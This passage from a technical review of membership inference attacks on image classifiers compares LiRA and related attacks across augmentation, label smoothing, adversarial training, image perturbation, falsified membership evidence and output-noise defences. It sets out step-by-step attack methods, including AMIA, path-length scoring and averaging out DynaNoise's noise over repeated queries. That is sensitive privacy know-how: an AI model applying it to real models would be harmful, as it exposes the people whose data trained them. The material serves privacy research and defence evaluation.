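The preprint also tests whether a method removes the difference between members and non-members or only hides it from these attacks. The test, which requires the model's weights, measures how much each image has to change before its loss falls below the median for training images. For the CIFAR-100 network without augmentation, the average change, in thousandths of the pixel range, was 1.1 for members and 8.0 for non-members. Under the strongest distillation, the averages were 2.4 and 6.7, although the loss-threshold attack's advantage had fallen to 0.216. Under the strongest cropping, they were 4.2 and 5.2. Cropping therefore seems to remove more of the difference than distillation.

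### LiRA's results for each augmentation

These early results depend on attacks that do badly at low false-positive rates. In *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022; a different team from Li, Li and Ribeiro) sorted CIFAR-100 training images into 20 groups by the same memorisation score that Kim and colleagues used. The maximum-probability attack found fewer members as the score rose, whereas LiRA did best on the images with high scores. The older attacks could therefore miss a change that augmentation makes in the risk to the images a network memorises.

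The researchers then trained 128 ResNet-18 models per augmentation, each on about half of 60,000 images. They attacked ten of the 128 with LiRA, using shadow models trained with the same augmentation as the target. In the table, every row below the second adds one method to shifts and flips, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 gap | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
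|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 20.4% | 46.0 | 54.3% |
| Shifts and flips | 7.2 | 8.2% | 29.7 | 34.2% |
| + Gaussian noise | 7.4 | 8.3% | 30.3 | 33.8% |
| + Colour changes | 7.3 | 8.2% | 29.7 | 34.2% |
| + Cutout | 6.9 | 7.7% | 29.7 | 34.7% |
| + Mixup | 6.7 | 5.2% | 28.5 | 32.7% |
| + Distillation | 6.7 | 7.0% | 27.2 | 28.7% |
| + Label smoothing | 7.1 | 5.2% | 27.8 | 39.2% |
| + Label noise | 7.2 | 5.9% | 28.1 | 19.5% |

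Ordinary shifts and flips made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, where they cut the TPR by 60% and raised test accuracy from 82.9% to 92.8%. This contradicts the view that augmentation chosen for accuracy gives no protection, at least for this one method.

Gaussian noise, colour changes and Cutout had little effect on the attacks. This may be because of the settings, which Li and colleagues chose partly for test accuracy. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the weakest of the 15 values they tried, and the Cutout square covered only 6% of the image. The experiment shows that these methods are harmless at such settings, but not what stronger versions would do.

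Mixup can raise or lower the attack's TPR on a ResNet depending on the rest of the training recipe, so a result for one network and recipe is a poor guide to others. Added to shifts and flips, it lowered the CIFAR-10 TPR by more than a third. Used alone on CIFAR-100, it raised the TPR from 54.3% to 75.9% and lowered test accuracy from 54.0% to 49.3%. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaMixup*, adjust the mixing during training and report a significantly lower risk with a good trade-off in accuracy. Jebreel and Sánchez cite Mosaic MixUp, a variant for vision transformers, as a defence. Li and colleagues did not test CutMix.

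They conclude that leakage follows the generalisation gap much less closely than earlier work suggested. Across the augmentations on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the gap and attack success was 0.71 for the maximum-probability attack but only 0.22 for LiRA. But the augmented models' gaps all lie between 6.7 and 7.4 points, and a correlation over such a narrow range can easily be weak. Moving from no augmentation to shifts and flips changes the gap by ten points, and leakage changes with it. The gap therefore seems to reflect large differences between training recipes fairly well, but small ones poorly.

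### Label smoothing against label noise

Label smoothing is the clearest case where the conclusion depends on which attack is used to measure leakage. With the maximum-probability attack, Li and colleagues found that smoothing increased leakage on all three of their image datasets. This agrees with Kaya and Dumitras and with Hintersdorf and colleagues' test on dog breeds. With LiRA, leakage rose on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but fell on CIFAR-10. The reason for the difference between datasets is unclear, but the results show that lowering the cap on confidence does not have a consistent effect on privacy.

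On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues used label smoothing with ε = 0.3, which gives the correct class a target of 0.703, and label noise at a rate of 0.3, which gives it an average target of about 0.7. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two methods minimise almost the same average loss. Yet LiRA found 39.2% of members with label smoothing and 19.5% with label noise.

The randomness of the noisy labels probably explains this, because the cap on confidence is nearly the same for smoothed and noisy labels. The network can fit a smoothed label exactly because it is the same on every pass, but a noisy label keeps changing, which makes it harder for the network to settle on one output for each image. Training accuracy was 100% with smoothed labels and 98.0% with noisy ones. Li and colleagues also found that label noise lowered the memorisation scores of many unusual images, which are the easiest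 to identify with LiRA.

This protection depends on drawing the wrong labels afresh. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images with permanently wrong labels to a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. They measured how far apart each image's IN and OUT scores were:

d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

The mislabelled images had much higher values than ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A network can only label a picture of a frog "truck" if it has memorised that picture, so an attacker who knows the wrong label can easily tell that the picture was in the training set.

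### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most harmful ones. Developers use it to make a classifier robust against adversarial examples, images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. The standard version, PGD-AT, looks for weights that solve

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

where δ is the change to the image x, y is its label, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The form is the same as SAM's objective, except that SAM perturbs the weights.

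Li and colleagues tested PGD-AT and three related methods. TRADES trains on the original image and adds a penalty if the altered version gets different probabilities. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the image to find a flatter minimum, and TRADES-AWP combines the two. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy on adversarial examples.

| Training | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 training accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-10 TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100 TPR at 0.1% FPR |
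|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 92.8% | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| PGD-AT | 38.8% | 99.2% | 82.2% | 23.8% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 96.2% | 80.0% | 17.9% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 93.2% | 82.6% | 10.6% | 39.9% |
| TRADES-AWP | 48.8% | 91.9% | 80.5% | 12.4% | 57.5% |

PGD-AT almost triples the TPR on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues explain that the network has to fit every adversarial example near a training image, which increases that image's influence on the weights. The effect was largest on images that standard training barely memorises. Adversarial training pulled the IN and OUT scores apart for a picture of a raccoon with a low memorisation score, but made little difference for a camel with a high score, whose IN and OUT scores were already well separated. Leakage generally increased with ε, at least up to 8, the value in the table.

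Overfitting could explain much of this. PGD-AT has a gap of 17.0 points on CIFAR-10, almost the same as standard training without augmentation (17.1), and their TPRs are also similar, at 23.8% and 20.4%.

The most robust of the adversarially trained models did not leak the most membership information, and Li and colleagues conclude that more robustness need not mean less privacy. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that AWP protects members while fitting them as well as PGD-AT does, because AWP's training accuracy was six points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14 points lower on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues' test of the Sharp optimiser has the same problem.

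The size of the effect also depends on the attack. Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a simpler attack that subtracts the average OUT score from the target's score. The TPR rose from 7.2% with standard training to 15.4% with PGD-AT, but barely increased with the other three methods (7.3% to 7.5%). Only the PGD-AT result follows the trend seen with LiRA, although Li and colleagues say that the trends match.

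### Guessing the augmentation wrongly

The attacker in these tests knows which augmentation the developer used. In Carlini and colleagues' mismatch tests, guessing the augmentation wrong weakened the attack more than any other mismatch. They trained target models with no augmentation, with mirroring, with mirroring and shifts, and with mirroring, shifts and Cutout, and varied the attacker's guess across the same four options. Stronger augmentation made the target models harder to attack.

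A wrong guess can also produce false positives. Suppose the developer used shifts, and the target gives a non-member a score of 4. Shadow models trained with shifts have an OUT mean of 4 on this image, so offline LiRA returns 0.5. Shadow models trained without shifts generalise worse and might have an OUT mean of 2. If the standard deviation is 1, offline LiRA then returns 0.977, which makes the non-member look like a member.

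*Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* reports a similar test, in which the shadow model was trained with flips and the target with random crops and rotations. Both AUC and TPR at 1% FPR fell, which the paper attributes to less overfitting. The test cannot separate that effect from the effect of wrongly guessing the target's augmentation, because the target's augmentation changed at the same time.

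An attacker who knows the augmentation also knows which altered copies of an image to submit. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) derives the optimal attack on a model trained with augmentation, and this attack judges a set of copies together. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that augmentation can make a model easier to attack in this way, even though the model generalises better. Its test used CIFAR-10 models trained on only 2,500 images. *Membership-Doctor*, however, found on six datasets that models trained with augmentation leaked less than models without it, even when the attacker used altered copies. Li and colleagues had a similar result. Their attack used ten copies per image against models trained with shifts and flips, and still found far fewer members than a single query did against models without augmentation.

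## Perturbing the queried image or the returned probabilities

An attacker who already has shadow models can, with little extra effort, query them and the target model with shifted and mirrored copies of an image. Attackers can also alter the image in ways chosen to reveal membership. Developers can respond by altering the probabilities their model returns. Someone who wants a false positive can alter the image before the test.

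### Combining the scores of several copies

With a single query, LiRA fits one Gaussian to an image's IN scores and another to its OUT scores. With k copies, every model produces a list of k scores, s = (s₁, …, s_k). The attacker then fits a multivariate Gaussian to each set of lists, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, explain. Its density is

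g(s; μ, Σ) = exp(−½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)) / √((2π)ᵏ · det Σ)

where μ lists the mean score for each copy. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each copy's score varies across models and how closely the scores of different copies move together. The attacker divides the IN density by the OUT density, as before.

The covariances matter because a model that is unusually confident about a photograph tends to be confident about its mirror image too. Suppose training on an image raises the mean score of both versions by 2, and every score has a standard deviation of 1. One query then gives a TPR of 14% at 0.1% FPR. A second query raises this to 40% if the two scores are uncorrelated, but only to 16% if their correlation is 0.8. An attacker who multiplied the two likelihood ratios as if the scores were independent would count the same evidence twice, turning a ratio of 20 into 400 if the scores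 were perfectly correlated.

In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, querying several shifted and flipped copies of an image raised LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR by about half, both online and offline. The copies probably help because training augmentation applies the same kinds of shifts and flips, so the network has fitted many of these versions too.

More copies also mean more quantities to estimate. With 18 copies, the number used in RMIA's main tests, each covariance matrix has 171 distinct entries. An attacker with 256 shadow models has only about 128 lists of IN scores to estimate them from.

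### Following confidence to the nearest mistake

Two attacks from 2022 measure how a classifier's output changes as an image moves towards an adversarial example. The attack by Del Grosso and colleagues finds the size of the smallest alteration that changes the label, and flags the image as a member if that size is large.

Jalalzai and colleagues measured what happens to the maximum class probability along the way. Their attack has four steps:

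1. Find an adversarial example x + δ close to the image x.
2. Query the target at N + 1 evenly spaced points on the straight line from x to x + δ.
3. Add up the absolute changes in the maximum class probability between neighbouring points.
4. Flag x as a member if the total is above a threshold.

If m(t) is the maximum class probability at x + t · δ, the score is

length = Σₖ |m(k/N) − m((k − 1)/N)|, for k = 1, …, N

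Jalalzai and colleagues expect confidence to peak around training images. They therefore say that a small amount of noise is enough to change a member's score, and that changing a member's label should take more noise. Both claims can be true because the score can fall long before the label changes. The next table gives an invented example, with the size of the alteration in arbitrary units.

| Size of alteration | Member's maximum probability | Non-member's maximum probability |
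|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50, label changes |
| 5 | 0.50, label changes | |

The first unit of noise lowers the member's score by 0.19 and the non-member's by only 0.06. The member still keeps its label for longer because it started with higher confidence. Its path length is 0.49, compared with 0.30 for the non-member.

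The two claims need separate evidence, since a steep enough drop could also make the label change at a smaller perturbation. Jalalzai and colleagues tested the first claim on 2,000 artificial data points in four classes, using a small network with two hidden layers of ten units. They added increasing amounts of noise to the points and used a statistical test to compare the scores before and after. The scores of training points changed detectably with less noise than those of test points. The same test on the inputs showed no such difference, so the noise had not simply disturbed the training points more.

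The comparison used a CIFAR-10 ResNet with the same weights that Del Grosso and colleagues used. It tested the attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The distance attack had an AUC of 0.54 and an accuracy of 54%, while the path-length attack had an AUC of 0.59 and an accuracy of 57%. These accuracies give advantages of only 0.08 and 0.14.

Even these figures may be too high. The member images in the main test had undergone training-time preprocessing such as padding, which an ordinary query image would not have. When Jalalzai and colleagues removed the padding, path length still worked better than distance, but they concluded that padding and similar preprocessing can help the attacks. They also found that success depended on which pretrained weights they attacked.

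Path length may add little to the simple threshold on the maximum class probability. If confidence only falls along the path, the changes add up to the starting confidence minus the final confidence. The two leading classes are nearly tied where the label changes, so the final confidence is about 0.5 or lower. If it is close to 0.5 for most images, the attack ranks them almost exactly by their original maximum probability, and only dips and rises along the path add information. The comparison did not include the simple threshold.

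Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. They need the target's gradients to find the adversarial example, and they use one threshold for all images, which works badly at low false-positive rates.

Another experiment by Jalalzai and colleagues suggests that an attacker may not need the exact training image. They trained a classifier to recognise glasses, using nine photographs of each of 39 people. It was more confident about new photographs of those people than about photographs of a fortieth person. However, they tested only one person who was not in the training data, so the difference could be due to that person's appearance.

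### Choosing the perturbation with shadow models

Ali, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations*, combined image perturbation with LiRA's per-image comparison. Their Adversarial Membership Inference Attack, AMIA, designs the perturbation on shadow models, so it needs only the target's output probabilities:

1. Split the images under test into two random halves. Train one shadow model on the attacker's data plus the first half, and another on the same data plus the second half.
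2. Repeat this N times with new splits, so that every image has N IN models and N OUT models.
3. For each image, search for a small perturbation that makes the average IN score exceed the average OUT score by as much as possible.
4. Fit Gaussians to the IN and OUT scores of the perturbed image.
5. Query the target with the perturbed image and compute LiRA's likelihood ratio.

Perturbing the queried image could help most with easy images. Suppose an image has an IN mean of 7, an OUT mean of 6.5 and standard deviations of 1. At 0.1% FPR, the TPR is about 0.5%. If a perturbation lowers the IN mean to 6 and the OUT mean to 4 without changing the standard deviations, the TPR rises to 14%, even though both groups of models are less confident.

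Ali and colleagues tested AMIA with N = 50 on 200 images from each dataset. They compared it with offline LiRA and EMIA, which trains its shadow models on labels supplied by the target. E-AMIA combines AMIA with those labels. The table shows TPR at 1% FPR. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Offline LiRA | EMIA | AMIA | E-AMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
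| MNIST | 2% | 0% | 6% | 4% |

The target networks were 90.6% accurate on Fashion-MNIST and 98.6% accurate on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, where the target was only 64.6% accurate on new images, offline LiRA was slightly better than AMIA at 1% FPR. The perturbations worked best when they changed no pixel value by more than 0.02, and larger ones made the attack worse.

These results depend on a few images. With about 100 members and 100 non-members, a 1% FPR allows one false positive, and AMIA identifies about four more members than offline LiRA on MNIST. The test set is too small to measure performance at 0.1% FPR.

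The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation, because AMIA uses IN scores and offline LiRA and EMIA do not. Ali and colleagues left out online LiRA because they calculated that it would need 10,000 shadow models. That figure assumes separate models for every image, but Carlini and colleagues' online version reuses the same models for all images, and AMIA's 100 shadow models would be enough to run it. Attacking the unperturbed images with those models would show how much of the improvement comes from the perturbation.

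Ali and colleagues also added random pixel noise to copies of the image, computed a separate likelihood ratio for each copy, and averaged the ratios. Carlini and colleagues had found no benefit from an earlier method that used the loss on noisy copies. Across four attacks, the method of Ali and colleagues raised the TPR at 1% FPR by an average of 2.5 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 0.25 points on MNIST. With about 100 members, the MNIST gain amounts to identifying about a quarter of one additional member image on average.

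### Making a non-member look like a member

Small changes to an image can falsify the evidence about membership as well as sharpen it. In *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone alters a non-member image before an examiner tests it. The alteration raises the target model's confidence in the correct label but is too small for people to notice. In the main tests, the person altering the image has access to the target model's weights.

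The table shows the AUC of four attacks on 2,000 members and 2,000 non-members, before and after altering the non-members. The alteration changes each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Attack R, an older method, compares the target model only with models that were not trained on the image.

| Dataset | Loss threshold | Attack R | LiRA | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
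| CIFAR-10, altered | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, altered | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| SVHN, original | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| SVHN, altered | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| CINIC-10, original | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| CINIC-10, altered | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that altered non-members usually look more like members than members do. With the loss threshold on CIFAR-10, this happens in about 95% of pairs of one member and one altered non-member. Larger images need even smaller changes. On ImageNet-100, changing pixel values by at most 1 lowered the loss threshold's AUC from 0.53 to 0.06.

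LiRA and RMIA are probably less affected than Attack R because they use the shadow models differently. Altering the image is likely to raise the shadow models' confidence too, though by less than the target's. Attack R compares the target only with OUT models, and the target is then more confident than almost all of them. RMIA's ratio stays close to 1 when the target's and shadow models' probabilities are both near 1. LiRA also uses scores from IN models, which trained on the image, and its likelihood ratio can fall when the target's score is higher than theirs.

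Gao and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how strongly the loss responds to tiny changes in the image, to detect altered images. The gradient is usually smaller for altered non-members than for members. Higher confidence doesn't fully explain the difference, because it remained among images with a true-class probability between 0.95 and 0.98, where the average gradient size was 0.93 for members and 0.58 for altered non-members.

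With access to the gradients, the detector had an AUC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10. An examiner who can only query the model can estimate the gradients by making small random changes to the image. With 100 random directions and two queries each, the AUC fell to about 0.82.

Gao and colleagues also tested what happens when someone knows about the detector and tries to keep the gradient large. The next table shows the results for LiRA on CIFAR-10.

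| Effort to avoid detection | Detector's AUC | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.59 | 0.71 |

LiRA's AUC on unaltered images is 0.72, and the deception lowered it by only 0.07. The strongest attempt to avoid detection removes almost all of that reduction. The trade-off might be more favourable to the deceiver against a loss-threshold attack, which is much easier to fool.

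An examiner can also multiply an attack's usual score by a weight that is small when the gradient is small. On CIFAR-10, in a test where half of the non-members were altered, this raised LiRA's AUC from 0.68 to 0.79 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 2.8% to 4.6%. Weighting doesn't always help at low false-positive rates. On CIFAR-100, every weighting reported for RMIA lowered its TPR at 1% FPR, from 26.4% to between 20.5% and 25.9%.

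These results matter most when the person supplying the image benefits from a positive result. In a copyright dispute, a photographer might submit an image and claim that a company trained its classifier on it. A positive result normally multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, but examiners measure the FPR on unaltered non-members. If the photographer may have altered the image, the relevant FPR is the share of altered non-members that the attack flags. When that share is as high as the TPR, a positive result is not evidence of membership.

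A detector with an AUC of 0.91 is not enough to settle such a case, because a real member would look more suspicious than an altered non-member about 9% of the time. A better safeguard is to get the image from a source the photographer does not control, such as an archive that copied it before the dispute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation fails if the examiner obtains the original image directly.

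### Adding noise to the returned probabilities

Developers can also perturb the model's output. Jia and colleagues introduced one such defense, MemGuard, in 2019. For each query, it searches for a small change to the probabilities that misleads an attacker's membership classifier without changing the predicted label. The search makes each query slower.

DynaNoise is a simpler method that Forough and Haddadi, in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, published in 2026. It adds more noise when the model is more confident:

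1. Compute the entropy H of the softmax probabilities.
2. Compute R = 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of classes. R is 1 for a completely confident prediction and 0 when all classes are equally likely.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ₀² · (1 + λR) to every logit.
4. Divide the noisy logits by a temperature T above 1 and apply the softmax.

For the logits (6, 2, 1), H is 0.129 and R is 0.88. With λ = 2, the noise variance would be about 2.8 times the base value σ₀².

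Forough and Haddadi compared DynaNoise with several other defences on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. One of these, HAMP, from *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, trains the model to be less confident and also replaces its output probabilities. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The last three columns show attack accuracy.

| Dataset and defence | Model accuracy | Maximum probability | Loss threshold | LiRA |
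|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 78.8% | 61.2% | 61.8% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MemGuard | 78.8% | 59.5% | 61.1% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, HAMP | 74.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DynaNoise | 78.1% | 50.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10, none | 79.6% | 58.2% | 60.0% | 57.2% |
| ImageNet-10, MemGuard | 79.6% | 58.0% | 60.2% | 57.2% |
| ImageNet-10, HAMP | 65.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
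| ImageNet-10, DynaNoise | 79.6% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 56.0% |

DynaNoise appears to remove most of the leakage on CIFAR-10 while lowering accuracy by less than one point, but on ImageNet-10 it barely affects the loss-threshold attack or LiRA.

The maximum-probability results are weak evidence of privacy because the attacker used a fixed threshold of 0.9, which a real attacker would lower. For the logits (6, 2, 1), a temperature of 2 alone lowers the maximum probability from 0.976 to 0.82, so the attack no longer flags the image as a member. If the defence pushes every image below 0.9, the attack classifies them all as non-members, and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%.

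When Forough and Haddadi varied the settings, temperature had a larger effect than either noise setting. This suggests that much of the apparent protection comes from temperature scaling. An attacker who sees all the probabilities and knows the temperature can reverse that scaling.

The noise is harder to reverse with one query, but an attacker can average it out over many. For classes i and j, T · (log pᵢ − log pⱼ) equals the true difference between their logits plus the difference between two zero-mean noise values. The average over q queries is therefore centred on the true difference, with a standard deviation of σ · √(2/q), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ = 1, 200 queries reduce the average's standard deviation to 0.1.

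Forough and Haddadi acknowledge this weakness and assume that attackers cannot repeat queries often. A developer could store the first answer and return it every time, but slightly shifted copies of an image would still get fresh noise. To block those, the developer would need to recognise similar queries.

DynaNoise is also not designed to stop attacks that read only predicted labels. The correctness baseline, for example, has an advantage equal to the generalisation gap. If the CIFAR-10 network classified 95% of its training images correctly, this baseline would infer membership with 58% accuracy without any defence. DynaNoise changes few labels, so it would not lower that figure much.

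### Unadapted attacks and the most exposed images

Aerni and colleagues argue that tests like these make defences look stronger than they are, partly because the attacks often don't take the defence into account. HAMP, for example, returns random probabilities that preserve only the order of the classes. An attack that thresholds those probabilities fails, even if the predicted label still leaks membership. The 50% figures for HAMP in the table therefore do not establish that its models are private.

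The same criticism applies to the LiRA test of DynaNoise. Forough and Haddadi used three shadow models and did not apply the defence to the shadow models' outputs. They also pooled the losses of all images to fit the two Gaussians, so the attack had no per-image thresholds. An adapted attacker would pass the outputs of many shadow models through DynaNoise, fit separate distributions for each image and combine several queries. DynaNoise might still do well against such an attacker, but the published test did not measure this.

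Averaging over images also hides the risk to the most exposed ones. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless defence that reveals whether one particular image was in the training set and nothing about any other. The attacker is certain about that image, but with 25,000 members the overall TPR rises by only 0.004 percentage points, and even TPR at 0.1% FPR would barely change.

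They then measured how much the risk varies between images for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. Across the whole dataset, LiRA with 64 shadow models identified 4% of members at 0.1% FPR. They also calculated a separate TPR for each image, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data. Each image was left out of the training data for about 10,000 of these models, so 0.1% FPR allowed about ten false positives per image. The most vulnerable image had a TPR of 99.9%.

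The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. Very few were close to the maximum. When Aerni and colleagues attacked the 500 most vulnerable images as a group, the TPR was 63%.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so one proposed test uses only 64. The evaluator adds each of 500 specially chosen images, called canaries, to the training sets of a random half of the models, and measures the attack only on those images. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels work well as canaries. Learning one wrong label doesn't help the model predict another, and the attack's TPR on these images was close to its TPR on the most vulnerable real image.

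A developer who wants to know how many people an attacker could identify needs the overall TPR, but someone with an unusual image in the training set needs the canary TPR, because it doesn't help them that the other images are safe. The canary TPR can overstate the risk for a carefully cleaned dataset that contains no mislabelled or strange images.

Aerni and colleagues used adapted attacks and canaries to test five defences, including HAMP and one that trains on the outputs of an ensemble. They did not test MemGuard or DynaNoise. None of the five effectively protected the most vulnerable images, and the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

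DP-SGD protected the canaries better than all five methods at similar accuracy. Every model reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas earlier comparisons used versions of DP-SGD with at most 80%. Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and added so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. DP-SGD's advantage at this level of accuracy is therefore an experimental result, and a stronger attack could overturn it.

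## How well the attacks work on well-regularised models

Aerni and colleagues found that weak attacks had made several defences look stronger than they were. Jebreel and Sánchez argue, by contrast, that earlier tests exaggerated LiRA's success because the target classifiers were far too confident about their training images. Those tests also used thresholds that an outsider could not have set, and half of the images tested were members. Their re-evaluation, published in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2026, changes all of these conditions.

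### The targets and the attack

The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Purchase-100 and GTSRB, a set of 51,839 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Jebreel and Sánchez trained up to three kinds of classifier on each:

- The baseline follows Carlini and colleagues' recipe, with flips, shifts and Cutout for images and a small weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.
- The regularised version uses more augmentation and twice the weight decay. It also uses dropout, which switches off a random 10% of a layer's units at each training step. For the shopping records in Purchase-100 the rate is 50%, with no augmentation.
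- The transfer-learned version starts from an EfficientNet-V2 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tunes it for five epochs, with even stronger dropout and weight decay.

The evaluation used 256 models of each kind, each trained on a random half of the data. Each model served once as the target, with the others as shadow models, and the attack queried 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image.

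The next table shows online LiRA's results when the attacker sets the threshold on the target itself. The loss ratio is the mean test loss divided by the mean training loss. The last column shows results for LiRA with variances shared across all images.

| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR with shared variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
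| CIFAR-10, baseline | 99.9% | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 98.8% | 94.1% | 1.88 | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, transfer | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.36 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 96.8% | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 79.8% | 68.2% | 1.50 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, transfer | 92.7% | 83.6% | 1.84 | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB, baseline | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1.37 | 0.27% | 0.32% |
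| GTSRB, transfer | 99.3% | 98.9% | 1.01 | 0.11% | 0.23% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 99.7% | 94.9% | 1.70 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 96.7% | 93.2% | 1.22 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Regularisation greatly weakens LiRA, and transfer learning usually weakens it further. Jebreel and Sánchez report that, on CIFAR-10, the TPR of LiRA with separate variances for each image fell by a factor of 3.8 with regularisation and 20 with transfer learning. If the attacker switched to shared variances once the target was regularised, the TPR would fall by a factor of only 2.9 with regularisation and 12 with transfer learning.

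They also conclude that this protection doesn't reduce accuracy, which holds for transfer learning on all three image datasets and for regularisation on CIFAR-10. But regularisation lowered test accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 points on Purchase-100. The transfer-learning results cover only the images used for fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the network leaks about the ImageNet images it was first trained on.

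### How many flagged images are members

LiRA reached a TPR of 8.8% at 0.1% FPR on Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with SGD. If an attacker tested 100,000 images, of which 1% were members, the attack would correctly flag 88 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members, for a PPV of 47%.

An outsider has to set the threshold using shadow models, so the FPR on the target may be higher than intended. If the FPR is 0.3% and the TPR stays the same, the attack wrongly flags 297 non-members and the PPV falls to 23%.

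| Members among the candidates | PPV if the FPR is 0.1% | PPV if the FPR is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 76.5% |
| 1% | 47.1% | 22.9% |

When members and non-members are equal in number, tripling the FPR lowers the PPV by about two percentage points, a drop that would be easy to overlook. When members are rare, the same change halves the PPV.

Jebreel and Sánchez measured how well thresholds transfer. For each target, they used the median of the thresholds that would give the intended FPR on each of the other models. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an intended FPR of 0.1%, averaged over the 256 targets.

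| Training and variances | TPR | Actual FPR | PPV, 50% members | PPV, 10% members | PPV, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, separate | 10.2% | 0.101% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
| Regularised, separate | 2.8% | 0.189% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Regularised, shared | 3.5% | 0.103% | 97.0% | 79.2% | 26.6% |
| Transfer, separate | 0.6% | 0.112% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |
| Transfer, shared | 0.8% | 0.101% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 7.9% |

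PPV falls mostly because the TPR is lower. The average FPR stays close to 0.1% in every row except the one for the regularised classifier with separate variances.

The problem is worse at an intended FPR of 0.001%. With separate variances, the actual FPR on regularised CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%, so a few targets must account for most of the false positives. The average PPV with 10% members was still 90.9%, but computing PPV from the average TPR and FPR gives only 43%. The 90.9% is an average over targets, whereas the 43% pools all the flagged images and so gives more weight to targets with many false positives. An attacker can't tell beforehand whether their target is one of these.

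Shared variances largely avoid this. At the same intended FPR, the actual rate was 0.002%, and the PPV was 96.7% when 10% of candidates were members and 80.1% when 1% were. The TPR was 0.64%, or about 160 of the 25,000 members. An outsider can therefore still identify a few members of a regularised classifier's training set with good precision. Against the transfer-learned classifier, the attack found only about 21 members, with a PPV of 83.5% when 10% of candidates were members.

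The shadow models in these tests had exactly the same training settings as the target, which probably made the attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work in which thresholds transferred poorly between datasets and architectures.

### Whether retraining exposes the same images

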